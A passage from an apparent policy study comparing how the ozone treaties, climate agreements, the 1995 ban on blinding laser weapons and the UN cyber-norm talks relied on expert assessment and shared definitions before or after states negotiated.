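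A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, told a US Senate panel that the idea that CFCs damage the ozone layer was "purely speculative". American consumers cut their demand for spray cans by more than half anyway, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that giving up spray cans was no great hardship. European governments thought the evidence was too weak to justify doing the same. Britain earned a good deal of foreign currency from CFC exports, and Imperial Chemical Industries, a large British producer, had considerable influence on the British government.

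The United States had already banned CFCs in spray cans, and from 1983 it asked other countries to do the same, which would have cost the United States almost nothing. The Europeans refused, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limit on any chemical. It obliges its parties to cooperate on research and monitoring, to exchange information, and to take "appropriate measures" against harm. States accepted these obligations while they still disagreed about how serious the danger was, and much of what they promised was to study it.

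### What scientists knew in September 1987

Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported that ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was falling each spring to about 40 per cent below its level in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish such a strange result. American and Japanese satellites had missed the drop because engineers had programmed their computers to discard readings so far outside the range of the models. In 1986 about 150 scientists of various nationalities published a nearly 1,100-page assessment of the subject for NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies. They concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone.

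Formal negotiations on a protocol began that December. The United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 per cent, and the European Community wanted only a freeze. On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, they settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998, with a freeze from 1992 on halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Scientists expected little ozone loss if everyone made the cut, but the figure was also a compromise, about halfway between the two proposals. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and the parties agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with states that did not join.

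Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, emphasised in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* how much was still unproven at that point. Thirty years of measurements showed no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted none for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The existing measurements of ultraviolet radiation at the Earth's surface showed a decrease rather than an increase. Most scientists considered the Antarctic "ozone hole" an anomaly that might have natural causes, because it did not fit the models.

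Much stronger evidence arrived soon after the signing. An expedition had been taking measurements in Antarctica while the delegates met, and about two weeks later its scientists announced high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over much of the northern hemisphere since 1969. Benedick wrote that this put the role of CFCs beyond dispute. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, interpreted the report more cautiously, as showing agreement that ozone was declining around the world but not on the cause. Sunstein listed the 1988 panel among the influences that led to the Protocol, which is impossible because the panel reported after the signing.

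When governments signed, they shared an account of how CFCs could destroy ozone and a forecast of what would happen if emissions grew, but they had no proof that CFCs had done any damage. Benedick called an accepted body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution". His claim is consistent with the lack of proof if shared understanding includes agreement on what remains uncertain, which is easier to reach than agreement that a danger is real.

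### How the parties tightened the limits

The experts of 1958 based their test-ban network on one set of estimates, and new data undid their agreement within months. The Montreal negotiators expected the science to change, so the Protocol provides for regular reviews with the help of expert panels. A qualified majority of the parties can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical for everyone without a new round of ratification, whereas under a consensus rule a single state could block the change.

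The parties soon had reason to use this procedure. The natural concentration of chlorine over Antarctica is about 0.6 parts per billion, and the ozone hole appeared only after the level passed 2. By the late 1980s the level was 3 and rising, so stabilising it there would have made the hole permanent. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries. Over time they extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

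Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, gives much of the credit to the panel on technology. His article *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts the panel's work with two studies from 1979, one by RAND and one by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. Both groups had consulted industry. RAND put the largest possible cut in American CFC use, at any price, at 25 per cent, and the committee put it at 50 per cent. People who favoured deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to prove the industry wrong.

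The parties set up the technology panel in late 1988. Its organisers recruited engineers mostly from companies that used CFCs and divided them into groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and other uses. Until 1990 they excluded CFC producers, because negotiators did not trust them. The members of each group knew enough to catch each other's exaggerations, and their differing commercial interests gave them a reason to do so. The groups often reported that cuts could go further and faster than people had believed, and their estimates were usually right or slightly too cautious.

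According to Parson, companies lent the panel their best engineers because the treaty already required a 50 per cent cut and they needed help finding substitutes. Before there was a binding limit, they had a strong incentive to insist that substitution was too hard. Here the treaty came first and produced the shared technical understanding. The panel's work helps explain why a modest treaty became a strict one, but not why states signed it in 1987.

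### The climate treaties

In the summer of 1987 Benedick suggested that the United States propose a similar assessment body for climate change, to replace a small and largely self-selected group of scientists. Some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental rules liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. The IPCC followed in 1988. Its authors review published research, and representatives of 195 governments then approve a summary line by line. Pouget and colleagues write that this process gives the findings political weight, but that each cycle takes five to seven years. They also note that critics have accused the panel of making its predictions too optimistic in order to reach compromise. Approval has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The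 UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026).

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC was certain that human emissions were adding to greenhouse gases and would warm the Earth's surface, but it did not expect to detect this effect unequivocally for a decade or more. Climate scientists were therefore in roughly the same position as ozone scientists in 1987, with a well-supported mechanism but no proof of harm. Governments responded in the same sequence as they had for ozone, with a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol in 1997.

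| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | 1985 | 1988 | Cooperate on research and monitoring; no limits on chemicals |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 1989 | Cut CFCs by 50 per cent by 1998 and freeze halons from 1992; stricter limits later |
| UN climate convention | 1992 | 1994 | Report emissions and adopt national programmes; no binding emission limits |
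| Kyoto Protocol | 1997 | 2005 | Industrialised states keep to individual limits, on average about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, in 2008–2012; no limits for developing states |
| Paris Agreement | 2015 | 2016 | Every party submits a climate plan every five years and reports on progress; no obligation to achieve the plan's target |

The 1992 climate convention is a treaty whose reporting duties bind the parties, although Grundmann describes it as "not binding". It has no numerical limits, which the United States had resisted. At Kyoto the American delegation accepted a 7 per cent cut, and the government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. Some other countries had promised less than it seemed. Russia agreed to keep its emissions at their 1990 level when they had already fallen to about 70 per cent of that, and German emissions had dropped steeply as the East German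 economy collapsed. In 2007 Sunstein expected most EU members to miss their targets. The countries that stayed in the protocol eventually met theirs, although the 2008 financial crisis helped and several had to buy credits from abroad.

The Paris Agreement set a common goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C but let each state choose its own contribution. This allowed nearly every country to join, including China and India. Even so, the United States left for the second time in January 2026.

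### Expert consensus and the framing of evidence

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) attributes the timing and strictness of the CFC rules to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. They gathered the evidence and took it to governments and manufacturers. Their most important success was persuading the United States and DuPont to shift their policies, which changed the situation for every other government and firm.

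Some of the dates suggest that scientific evidence changed industry's position. An American industry coalition of about 500 companies accepted the idea of international controls in September 1986, after the major scientific assessment and the discovery of the ozone hole. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The international panel reported in mid-March, and less than two weeks later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Little else had changed in those weeks, so the new evidence is the most likely reason for DuPont's decision.

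The shift in 1986 has other possible causes. Producers had made progress on substitutes by then. Rabe (2026) notes that some large American firms were already patenting the next generation of chemicals and saw an advantage in a treaty that would spread their use. American companies had also complained that the spray-can ban gave European competitors an unfair advantage, which international rules would remove. It is difficult to say how much of the change was due to science.

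Another difficulty is who counts as a member of the expert network. A chart in UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, based on Haas's work, includes Molina, Rowland and the NASA scientist Robert Watson, but also Benedick and John Negroponte, a senior State Department official. If the officials who made American policy count as members, the community's influence on that policy is not very surprising.

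Climate change is the harder test for Haas's argument. Scientists had measured atmospheric carbon dioxide continuously since 1958, and in 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". This was more than ozone scientists could say about CFCs when states signed the Montreal Protocol. Despite this consensus on the cause, the US Senate voted 95–0 in July 1997 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or set no limits for developing countries in the same period.

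Defenders of the theory could reply that climate scientists did not agree on what governments most needed to know. Grundmann notes that the IPCC's 2013 report still put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, a range that could make the problem look minor or catastrophic. The IPCC narrowed the range to between 2.5 and 4 °C in 2021, but countries have not replaced the Paris Agreement's voluntary targets with binding ones.

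Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) offers another account, in which facts determine policy only after someone has interpreted them. According to *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of the book, Litfin treats knowledge and power as influencing each other and the framing of evidence as central. Her account fits the disagreement of the mid-1980s quite well. American and European officials had access to much the same science, but the Americans saw it as a reason for precaution and the Europeans saw it as a reason to wait.

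Framing also helps account for the influence of the ozone hole, which made the danger easy to picture before scientists could explain the hole. The timing fits, because the hole became public in May 1985, before American industry and then the US government changed their positions. But framing does not explain why each side preferred its own interpretation. In Britain's case, the government's concern for its chemical industry is a simpler explanation. Climate change has had no single image as powerful as the hole, though public alarm after the hot summer of 1988 helped put it on the agenda. That was enough to produce a convention in 1992, but not limits that the United States would ratify.

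### Costs, benefits and substitutes

Sunstein argues that the American government supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of how each would affect Americans. The Montreal figures are estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency, in billions of 1985 dollars. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in billions of 1990 dollars.

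| For the United States | Montreal, all parties comply | Montreal, US acts alone | Kyoto, all parties comply | Kyoto, US acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

By these estimates, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, but would have lost from Kyoto even with full compliance. The estimated benefits of Kyoto are small partly because Nordhaus and Boyer expected the protocol to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. Sunstein also notes that the Montreal Protocol would have failed the Senate's 1997 test, since it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The Senate had nevertheless ratified it unanimously, which suggests that the extra time mattered much less when the treaty was cheap.

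The order of events only partly supports the argument. The American government had already adopted its position on ozone before the president's Council of Economic Advisers produced its study. The study then helped to defeat officials who opposed strict controls and tried to reverse that position in 1987. The Kyoto estimates come from a book published in 2000, three years after the Senate vote. Sunstein claims only that senators had a rough sense that the treaty would cost a lot and achieve little, not that they knew these figures.

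This explanation does not fit Europe well, where governments resisted controls for a decade even though Europeans faced much the same risk of skin cancer as Americans. The interests of a few chemical companies explain that resistance better than the costs and benefits to the public. The calculations also depended on the science. Nearly all the estimated benefits of the Montreal Protocol came from preventing about five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and nobody could have made that estimate without Molina and Rowland's hypothesis and the models that followed. Scientists had to persuade officials that the danger was plausible before economists could estimate its cost.

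Parson's explanation is related but puts more weight on what people knew about alternatives. The IPCC's reports on reducing emissions covered broad themes and involved few engineers from industry, so governments learned little about what particular industries could do. A better panel might have lowered the expected cost of a climate treaty, but it could not have made ozone depletion and climate change problems of the same size. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, while nearly every part of a modern economy emits greenhouse gases. Magraw (2008) criticised Sunstein for underestimating this difference, though a larger difference would strengthen the case that costs mattered.

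Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do little harm to ozone but trap a great deal of heat. In 2016, according to a timeline from Duke University, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment to limit HFCs because of their effect on the climate. Less than a year after the Paris Agreement had let every state set its own target, governments accepted binding schedules for one group of greenhouse gases. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The two agreements offer something close to a controlled comparison because the same body of climate science lay behind both, but HFCs had relatively few producers and known substitutes, and the parties already had a working treaty and technology panel.

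## Expert meetings and the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons

In October 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people, a weapon that no army had yet used on any scale. Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of war and promotes the law that protects them, had brought experts together to work out what such lasers would do. The ban is therefore the closest precedent for the idea that experts should agree on the dangers of a new technology before states negotiate a treaty on it. The ozone negotiators, by contrast, were dealing with chemicals that factories had produced for decades.

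Armies have used lasers to measure the distance to targets since the mid-1960s, and later began using them to guide bombs and missiles. Even a fairly weak beam can damage sight, because the eye focuses it onto a tiny spot on the retina. This concentrates the beam's energy 100,000 times, according to *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), an opinion by US Army lawyers reproduced by the ICRC. American companies began developing lasers as weapons in the mid-1970s, according to Peters's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Peters was a consultant to Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban.

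### The four expert meetings

*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by an ICRC lawyer who worked on the ban throughout, recounts how Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference in 1986 to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states interested in such weapons objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then found signs in military journals that they were real, and called the first meeting in June 1989. Laser specialists, military experts, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers attended and recommended further study.

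A second meeting, in mid-1990, dealt with lasers and the eye. The ICRC (1994) later summarised the specialists' findings. The weapons then under development could permanently blind a person at a kilometre or more. At that range the beam could be about 50 centimetres wide, so aiming it would not be very difficult. Destroying an electronic sensor took much the same energy and wavelength as destroying an eye, so a weapon sold for use against equipment would also work against people. Doctors could not repair a burned retina, and goggles would block only a limited range of known wavelengths.

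The third meeting, that November, addressed the common argument against a ban that being blinded is better than being killed and no worse than other war wounds. Surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other injuries and concluded that it was exceptionally disabling, even compared with the worst of them. It almost always caused severe depression, often for many years. The experts also estimated that serious eye damage might make up 25 to 50 per cent of all casualties if armies used lasers to blind on purpose. In the Vietnam War, eye injuries had made up 5 to 9 per cent.

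That estimate was probably much too high. Carnahan (1996), in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, pointed out that only 23 per cent of the 12,958 wounded Afghans in the ICRC's own figures had bullet wounds. Mines and shell fragments had wounded most of the others, so one more weapon that soldiers must aim directly seems unlikely to account for half of all casualties. Carnahan, a former US Air Force lawyer, had helped to coordinate the Army's 1988 opinion.

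At the fourth meeting, in April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed law and policy with some of the scientists. The officials attended in a personal capacity, as in Track 2 talks. Several military experts doubted that armies would ever use blinding lasers widely. The device would make each rifle heavier and more expensive, soldiers would have to carry batteries as well as ammunition, and a running enemy's eyes are a small target.

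The lawyers disagreed about whether deliberate blinding was already illegal. The law of war forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning suffering out of proportion to their military usefulness. In the 1988 opinion that the ICRC reprinted, the Army's lawyers had argued that blinding lasers pass this test, since other weapons that blind people often kill them too. They also saw a contradiction in a ban, because a rangefinder aimed at a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, but nobody could use a laser against a soldier walking ten metres away.

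Despite this disagreement, the great majority of participants wanted a specific treaty rule and suggested adding it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They agreed on what lasers do to eyes, and mostly on what governments should do, but not on the existing law or on how useful the weapon would be, so they fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community only loosely.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

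The CCW dates from 1980 and is structured as a framework convention. Its main text sets general rules, such as those for amendment and entry into force, and separate protocols restrict particular weapons. The first three protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it.

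This design makes it easy to restrict another weapon without renegotiating the whole treaty, and states have used the same forum since 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. But the CCW makes decisions by consensus. In 1994 the ICRC also criticised its "total lack of implementation mechanisms", as the treaty had no inspections and no body to investigate complaints.

In 1993, France requested a review conference because of public anger about landmines. Lasers got onto the agenda only because Sweden kept pressing for the conference to be allowed to consider new protocols. A group of governmental experts met four times to prepare for the conference. At the third meeting, in August 1994, twelve of the thirteen states that spoke on lasers supported a ban on using them to blind. By January 1995, 25 states had expressed support for a protocol. Only the United States opposed having any protocol, but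 under a consensus rule its opposition would have been enough to prevent one.

### The change in American policy

The ICRC had published the experts' full reports in 1993 and sent them to every state. In September 1994 it issued an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. That same month, US Army lawyers reviewed the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted weapon that located and disabled optical equipment. Despite the experts' findings, they again concluded that using lasers against people was lawful, even if it blinded them permanently. In February 1995 President Clinton told members of Congress that talks on lasers might distract from the more urgent problem of landmines.

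The pressure increased that spring. Norinco, a Chinese company, advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. In May Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Secretary of Defense William Perry to support a ban. Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage and further contacts by the ICRC with prompting a high-level review in the Pentagon.

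The United States reversed its position abruptly. On 31 August the military signed a $16.8 million contract for 75 units of the Laser Countermeasure System, a third of them for training. The next day Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and backed negotiations on a treaty. The Pentagon cancelled the programme on 5 October, the day negotiators in Vienna finished their text. The conference adopted the text as Protocol IV on 13 October but, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, failed to complete its other main task, stronger rules on landmines.

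### What the Protocol covers

The drafts became narrower as negotiations went on. One useful comparison is whether each would forbid a soldier to blind someone deliberately with an ordinary rangefinder.

| Text | Main prohibition | Deliberate blinding with a rangefinder |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, August 1994 | Using lasers against people to damage their eyesight seriously, or when this is the expected result | Forbidden |
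| ICRC, August 1994 | Blinding as a method of warfare, with any weapon | Forbidden |
| Chairman's draft, January 1995 | Using lasers to blind people as a method of warfare; using lasers designed primarily to blind | Forbidden |
| Protocol IV, October 1995 | Using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind permanently | Not expressly forbidden; states must take precautions against blinding |

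Britain and the United States opposed an explicit ban on blinding as a method of warfare. They feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the delegates should worry more about the victims. Under the compromise in Article 2, states must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people, including by training their forces. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental effect of legitimate laser use. Most states would have accepted the broader ban, and several announced that they interpreted the Protocol as containing it anyway.

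The central definition, in Article 1, closely follows Perry's announcement. Delegates disagreed about the word "specifically". The Americans said it covered weapons that had blinding as only one of their functions, while the French took it to mean "exclusively". At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators wrote the American meaning into the text. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) therefore applies to lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

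The ban defines a blinding laser weapon by its purpose instead of its power or wavelength. Nobody in Vienna proposed a technical description, and the ICRC thought writing one would cause long delays. A limit based on wavelength could also have covered the rangefinders that armies wanted to keep. But a weapon's purpose is hard to verify. Dazzlers, which are lasers meant to impair sight temporarily, fall outside the ban, even though any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.

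Article 4 of the Protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. Vision counts as seriously disabled if it is worse than 20/200 on the Snellen scale. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight sees from 200 feet. The United States had proposed a threshold of 20/400, which would have excluded a victim with 20/300 vision.

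John Marshall, a specialist who had contributed to the ICRC meetings, argued in Vienna against using a figure on the Snellen scale. The scale measures how blurred a person's vision is, which suits diseases like cataracts, but a laser destroys patches of the retina. Marshall recommended describing how far the injury disables the victim. Some delegations insisted on a number to make violations easier to establish, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The final text includes both the description and the number. It also measures sight with both eyes open, so a soldier who loses one eye and keeps normal vision in the other does not meet the threshold. The states adopted a definition they knew was scientifically unsatisfactory and agreed that they could return to it later.

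The ban's biggest gap concerns binoculars and gunsights. It protects only "unenhanced" vision, meaning sight with the naked eye, glasses or contact lenses, and Article 3 treats lasers "used against optical equipment" as legitimate. Yet a laser aimed at ordinary binoculars passes through them and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argued that nobody could call such an injury incidental. Carnahan considered anti-optical lasers lawful and thought that injuring a sniper's sighting eye was a discriminating way to stop him.

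The negotiators also left production out of the ban. Ten states wanted to include it, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Austria had more success with a ban on transfers, arguing that a party might otherwise pass the weapon to a state outside the treaty.

### Expert influence and military value

The meetings helped change what many governments believed. Most had dismissed the weapon in 1986, but by 1995 a large group wanted to ban it. The medical findings gave supporters of a ban an answer to the claim that blinding was humane, and the 1991 participants had suggested the legal form that the ban took. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written with a Harvard law clinic in 2015, argues that experts also changed how armed forces saw their interests. Participants in the 1991 meeting heard that rich countries would keep their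 lead in these weapons for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons.

That would support Haas's boldest claim, but the evidence is weak. American intelligence had warned about Soviet blinding lasers since the late 1970s, so the Pentagon did not need the ICRC to tell it that its soldiers were vulnerable.

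The other explanation is that states gave up very little by accepting the ban. Perry found few senior officers who thought blinding was useful or appropriate. Another Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Carnahan called the military value of a rifle designed to blind the naked eye "marginal at best". In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) added that states knew exactly what they were giving up and had alternatives, such as the dazzlers that American forces later used in Iraq.

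Some people still valued the weapon, however. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons, and the Army had planned to buy about 2,500 units of the system that the Pentagon cancelled. Low military value cannot explain the timing either, since the doubts that officers expressed in 1991 had not stopped the Army from defending the weapon in 1994. The publicity of 1995 fits the timing better. Campaigners drew on the expert meetings for their medical case, but Human Rights Watch had investigated the American programmes itself. The experts probably won the ban its supporters, while the weapon's modest value and the narrow wording made the ban acceptable to the United States.

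States agreed on the Protocol but never settled whether deliberate blinding was already illegal, the question that had divided the 1991 meeting. India supported the Protocol because it thought existing law already prohibited the practice, and Argentina supported it because no treaty covered laser weapons.

### Compliance and later challenges

The first dispute came within weeks, in November 1995, when a US Army lawyer wrote that the Protocol's negotiators had meant to prevent only mass blinding and had not made it illegal to blind an individual soldier. Perry rejected this reading in May 1996, as Peters recounts.

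The Protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). vLex's copy of the UN's treaty record, *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*, lists 109 parties, including the United States, which did not ratify until 2009.

In 2015 Crootof wrote that no party had ever violated the ban and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's claim that nobody had produced them is too strong, because American companies had built prototypes before the ban and Norinco had offered its laser for sale, although it seems to have withdrawn it afterwards. In the early 1980s the Royal Navy had put lasers on ships to dazzle attacking pilots, and these could cause permanent blindness. The good record since the ban is only moderate evidence that the treaty works,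 because armies may have had little interest in using the weapon anyway and nobody inspects their arsenals.

Lasers that blind people temporarily remain in use. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a military-grade laser, and China denied the accusation. Even if the accusation is true, Protocol IV would not cover a device designed only to dazzle.

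Medical advances may also eventually change which injuries count as permanent blindness under Article 4. If doctors learn to restore sight after a retinal burn, that injury may no longer qualify. A commentary on the website Just Security disputes the ICRC's claim that victims of laser blinding have no prospect of recovery, citing rapid progress in treating blindness.

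## Expert groups and voluntary norms on state behaviour in cyberspace

States have been discussing at the UN since 2004 what they may do to each other's computer networks, and have agreed on eleven voluntary norms but no treaty. Other negotiators concluded binding treaties on cybercrime in 2001 and 2024. Both sets of talks dealt with the same technology and involved many of the same governments, so we can learn a good deal about what a treaty needs by comparing them. A regional organisation also promised to work towards a common glossary, which directly tested the idea that definitions come first.

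### The UN groups and their reports

UN documents on state behaviour in cyberspace use the term "information and communications technologies" (ICTs). Groups of governmental experts did most of the early work on the subject. So many of their members were diplomats that the groups were hardly an epistemic community in Haas's sense. From 2019 the General Assembly also ran working groups open to every member state.

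| Body | Members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2004–2005 | 15 states | No agreed report |
| Expert group, 2009–2010 | 15 states | Called for dialogue on norms and for common terms |
| Expert group, 2012–2013 | 15 states | International law applies to states' use of ICTs |
| Expert group, 2014–2015 | 20 states | Eleven voluntary norms |
| Expert group, 2016–2017 | 25 states | No agreed report |
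| Expert group, 2019–2021 | 25 states | Guidance on each norm; humanitarian law named for the first time |
| Working group, 2019–2021 | All UN members | Endorsed the earlier agreements, including the norms |
| Working group, 2021–2025 | All UN members | Agreed on a permanent forum |
| Global Mechanism, from 2026 | All UN members | First substantive meeting in July 2026 |

The 2010 group recommended that states work out common terms and definitions, according to Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025). The 2013 group didn't have these, but its members reached a more important agreement that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with ICTs. No UN group had concluded this before, as the Australian government pointed out in *Australia welcomes UN cyber report*. The members left the harder question of how the law applies for further study.

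In 2015 the next group agreed on the eleven norms. Under them, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, and should not attack another country's computer emergency response teams. They should help a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack and report software vulnerabilities responsibly. Under the best-known norm, a state should not intentionally damage infrastructure such as power grids through ICT activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". Because of this qualification, the norm depends on the question that the 2013 group had left open. Two governments can both endorse it and still disagree about whether a particular attack on a power station is allowed.

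The drafters were just as careful about the law of war. The UN's 2015 report lists the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without naming international humanitarian law, to which they belong. It also refers to a right to take measures that the Charter recognises, but does not use the word "self-defence".

### Why the 2017 group failed

The next group tried to be explicit. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) identifies three disputed additions to the 2015 text: humanitarian law, the right of self-defence, and the right to respond to another state's wrongful acts. The last referred indirectly to countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful but that a victim state may take to make an offending state stop. Cuba rejected the draft, and by most accounts so did Russia and China. The group broke up on 23 June 2017 without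 a report.

In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group*, Markoff (2017), the American member and a State Department official, blamed the governments that would not affirm these rules, writing that they seemed to believe they could act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints". Markoff also argued that the rules would have a calming effect because they restrain both the original attack and the victim's response. Cuba objected that the draft would help turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations, and its expert, Rodríguez (2017), appealed to Latin America's declaration of itself as a zone of peace. A commentary in The Cipher Brief suggested that Russia and China feared the United States would use the text to justify retaliation.

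Both sides seem to have understood the three additions in much the same way. The text would have confirmed that a state could hit back after a serious cyberattack, and they disagreed about whether they wanted that, so clearer definitions would not have helped.

*The Year in Review*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes two accounts of the collapse. In one, members had settled about 95 per cent of the report before Cuba blocked it at the last moment. In the other, failure was inevitable because China, Russia and the United States saw conflict in cyberspace so differently. Events in 2021 suggest the truth lies somewhere in between. That year's expert group named humanitarian law, but partly met Cuba's objection by noting that this law applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict. The group did not settle when a cyber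 operation amounts to armed conflict, and it said nothing explicit about countermeasures.

On 11 July 2025 the second working group adopted the final report that led to the Global Mechanism. Several governments added their own interpretations, which the UN collected in a *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025). At the mechanism's first substantive meeting, delegates worried about ransomware, attacks on hospitals and undersea cables, and the use of AI to find vulnerabilities and speed up attacks. UNIDIR's summary, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, also records disputes over whether the chair alone should choose the leaders of the thematic groups and whether governments should be able to object to accrediting non-governmental participants.

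### "Information security" and "cybersecurity"

An older disagreement was over what the talks should cover. Western governments wanted to discuss cybersecurity, meaning the protection of networks and data against intrusion and damage, while Russia and China spoke of information security, which can also include the content carried on those networks. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct for information security at the UN. Among other things, it asked states to help curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines another country's political, economic and social stability. In *Back to Square One?*, the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, counts the dispute over a code of this kind among the early signs of the 2017 split.

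Suppose that one state's intelligence service shuts down part of a neighbour's power grid with malicious software, steals and publishes a political party's emails, and pays for a news site that urges the neighbour's citizens to protest. A treaty that protected only networks and data would forbid the attack on the grid and the theft of the emails, but not the news site, because running it involved no break-in. A treaty on information security could forbid all three. It could also give the neighbour a legal argument for blocking similar sites and demanding that other governments silence their authors, even if they were exiled journalists with no link to any intelligence service.

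Neither side has kept strictly to its own usage. The General Assembly asked the 2014 group to promote "common understandings" of threats "in the sphere of information security", and Western states accepted this wording, probably because a mandate to study threats forbids nothing. Disinformation was also among the main concerns at the July 2026 meeting. But the two sides' priorities have changed little. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) that Moscow still sees the greatest danger in the use of ICTs to undermine sovereignty and interfere in states' internal affairs.

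### The glossary that the OSCE gave up

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 members, including Russia and the United States. On 3 December 2013 its Permanent Council adopted eleven confidence-building measures for cyberspace, which are politically but not legally binding. In the ninth, members undertook to exchange lists of their national terms, with definitions, and eventually to "endeavour to produce a consensus glossary" (OSCE, 2013). Russia attached a statement about the right of states to govern the Internet in their "national information space", a phrase that such a glossary would have had to define.

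Members made good progress with the lists. In 2014, a Swiss-funded project at New America, an American think tank, produced a *Compilation of Existing Cybersecurity and Information Security Related Definitions*. In 2020, a Serbian-led team of university students found more than 1,800 defined terms in 225 documents. Their public website now lists over 2,000. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) reports that the consensus glossary is no longer an objective, because the terms themselves often contain states' political and ideological differences. The OSCE settled on the label "cyber/ICT security" and continued its work.

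Other measures worked without agreed definitions. Under the eighth measure, governments name contacts whom others can reach in a crisis, and the OSCE tests the network twice a year. In the simplest test, the contacts have 24 hours to confirm their details. The Czech Republic used the network during the COVID-19 pandemic to warn others of attacks on hospitals, and Kazakhstan used it to request information during an incident. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas cites the ninth measure as an example of how such steps can build consensus on terms in a new field. For American and Chinese experts compiling glossaries of AI terms, the ninth measure is a good precedent for exchanging definitions but a poor one for agreeing on them.

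### Why states could define cybercrime

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, requires its parties to criminalise certain acts and to help each other investigate them. The offences include breaking into computers, intercepting data, damaging systems and computer fraud. They also cover some content, notably images of child sexual abuse. Negotiators left racist and xenophobic material to a separate 2003 protocol because a ban would have conflicted with free-speech law in the United States.

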